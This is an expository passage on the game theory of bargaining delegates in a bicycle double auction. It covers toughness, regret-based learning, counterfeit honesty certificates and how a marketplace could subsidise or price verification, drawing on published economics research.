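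Visibility also helps bargainers who are merely tough. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, studied sellers who come to feel during a negotiation that the good is worth more to them than it really is, and buyers who come to feel that it is worth less. If the other side can see this, it adjusts its offers, and the tough party may earn more. Heifetz and Segev found that a population ends up moderately tough under a broad class of bargaining procedures.

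Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) work out the effect in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* for the same double auction as the bicycle's. Let e be the seller's toughness and t the combined toughness of both sides, each as a fraction of $1,000. By their formula, the seller's average gain in dollars is

70.31 × (1 − t)³ + 281.25 × (1 − t)² × e.

Toughness reduces the first term by narrowing the range in which the two can trade. But the seller has overestimated what it is giving up, so each sale earns it more than it seems to at the time, and the second term adds back this difference.

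Against a buyer with no toughness, the seller does best with a toughness of about $111, which raises the seller's average gain from $70.31 to $74.07 and lowers the buyer's to $49.38. The buyer has the same incentive to be tough, and in equilibrium each has a toughness of $100. They then trade in 18% of meetings instead of 28%, and each gains $54 on average, so both are worse off than if neither were tough.

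This doesn't contradict Dekel and colleagues, because Heifetz and Segev considered only different degrees of toughness. Nobody in their population was tough with most people and open with a few. A developer can build either kind of delegate, and can prove its toughness with the same technology that proves honesty.

Other research suggests that toughness isn't limited to this auction. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) found that in almost every game, a player benefits from some distortion of their goals. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) found that tough bargainers can survive in a two-stage game of competing demands and waste almost the entire surplus. But when one side makes a final offer, selection eliminates those who refuse low offers, unless the proposer can directly observe that they are committed to refusing.

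### Learning to bid from regret

Bargainers can become tougher even when they observe nothing about each other. In *The Evolution of Bidding Behavior in Private-Values Auctions and Double Auctions*, Saran and Serrano modeled traders who usually repeat their last offer but occasionally change it when they see that a different offer would have earned more. Traders are more likely to change an offer the more they regret it. In the long run, they settle on the offer that minimizes their greatest possible regret.

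For the buyer who values the bicycle at $700, this is a bid of $466.67. If the seller asks just over that, the buyer misses a gain of about $233. If the seller asks $0, the buyer pays about $233 for a bicycle it could have had for free. A higher bid would increase the possible overpayment, and a lower bid would increase the possible missed gain. Sellers learn to ask too much in the same way, so each side averages $41.67, the same as when two strategic bargainers mistake each other for truthful bidders.

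The result changes if traders can adjust their offers only slightly each time. Bidding a dollar less can never save the buyer more than 50 cents, while bidding a dollar more may win a sale worth hundreds. Regret then pushes bids up close to the buyer's true value. A marketplace might get more truthful bids by limiting how much a learning delegate can change its bidding between sales, though this wouldn't restrain software that calculates its best bid in advance.

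Tougher opponents make disclosure more attractive. The table assumes that a disclosing delegate bargains with bluffers just as they bargain with each other.

| How bluffers bargain | Average gain when two bluffers meet | Extra gain when two disclosing delegates meet | Adoption needed to cover a $5 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual equilibrium offers | $70.31 | $13.02 | 38% |
| Each side has a visible toughness of $100 | $54.00 | $29.33 | 17% |
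| Offers learned from regret | $41.67 | $41.67 | 12% |

If bluffing delegates keep getting tougher, their principals may find it easier to leave that market, though they still need enough others to leave with them.

### Counterfeit honesty

Biologists call a visible mark a "green beard" if its bearers help each other. The threat is a "falsebeard", which has the mark and accepts help but gives none. Koliofotis points out that Frank's model contains only honest people with the honest mark and dishonest people without it. Dishonest people with the mark would take over, but Frank leaves them out without explaining why they couldn't exist.

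Koliofotis defends Frank's broader idea with what he calls a red beard, a signal that has the same cause as the trait it signals. If the same emotion makes a person both cooperate and blush, evolution can't remove the cooperation and keep the blush. The software equivalent is a proof that comes from the program that does the bargaining. An attestation that covers the running program and each of its messages is closer to a red beard than an "honest delegate" logo, which is a green beard because anyone can copy it.

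A bluffer that passes the check with a counterfeit certificate and reports two-thirds of its value to an honest delegate averages $111.11, while the honest delegate averages $37.04. Once 28% of certificate holders are frauds, honest delegates do better to ignore certificates. Frauds earn more than genuine adopters, so they will multiply until they reach that share unless something stops them.

If the only penalty for exposed frauds is having to bargain as ordinary bluffers, a check must catch about 68% of frauds to make fraud unprofitable in an honest market. Liability for false statements can make up for weaker checks. If only 10% of frauds are caught, each must pay more than $237 in compensation. If 1% are caught, each must pay more than $2,737, which is more than any of these bicycles is worth. It is harder to stop a principal from giving an honest program a false limit, because the program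 passes every check and there may be no evidence of the fraud.

Penalties may also affect the level of trust a market settles at. *Equilibrium trust* (Anderlini and Terlizzese, 2017) models people who trust less when others cheat them more often than they expected, until their expectations are accurate. In the model, the same society can have more than one stable level of trust. A temporary campaign against counterfeits in the bicycle market could similarly have a lasting effect if it kept adoption above the tipping point, but little effect if it ended too soon.

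### What a marketplace can change

Letting delegates choose their partners lowers the tipping point. Suppose each disclosing delegate sees five possible partners and picks another disclosing delegate if there is one. When 9% of parties use disclosing delegates, each has a 38% chance of finding another, which is enough to cover a $5 check. With ten possible partners, 5% adoption is enough. Truthful bidders benefit less from such a market, because strategic bargainers are also looking for them. Strategic bargainers have less reason to seek out disclosing delegates, which make shaded offers to anyone who can't pass the check.

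Repeated dealing has a similar effect. If two parties expect to meet ten times and need to verify each other only once, the check costs 50 cents per meeting, and adoption pays from about 4%. They must still make sure that neither has since replaced its delegate. In a working paper on repeated trust with costly verification, Georgy Lukyanov of the Toulouse School of Economics finds that inspections should taper off as a reputation grows, and he applies this to auditing, certification and platform governance. But in the version of Frank's model for the bicycle, bluffers return if checks become too rare.

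A marketplace could also pay for verification until enough people have adopted honest delegates. Suppose adoption rises steadily from zero to 38% over 100 days, and everyone bargains once a day. Covering the adopters' losses would cost an average of 32 cents per trader per day, or $32 per trader over the 100 days. If everyone then adopted honest delegates, each trader would gain $8.02 a day compared with a market of bluffers.

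Rewarding completed sales is a worse use of the money. If nobody were tough, a marketplace could bring about every worthwhile bicycle sale by paying each side $167 for trading, and recover the money by charging every participant a fee. But Heifetz, Segev and Talley show that a bigger prize makes toughness more profitable. Each side's toughness rises from $100 to $167, and the marketplace has to pay each of them $333 to get the same result. They found that rules narrowing the range of permitted bargains can reduce both toughness and misrepresentation, as can weaker property rights, such as joint ownership, under which neither party is simply a buyer or a seller.

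The marketplace's incentives may change as honest delegates spread. *Screening ethics when honest agents keep their word* (Alger and Renault, 2006) studies an employer who can offer different terms to honest and dishonest workers. The employer gains from separate terms only if workers are likely to be honest and well matched to the task, and such terms leave honest workers with less of the gains. By the same logic, a marketplace might ignore honest delegates while they are rare and start charging them more once they are common. With a $5 check and full adoption, it could charge each honest delegate up to $8.02 per meeting before their principals would do better with bluffers. Charging them early would be riskier, since a $3 fee per meeting would raise the tipping point from 38% to 61%.
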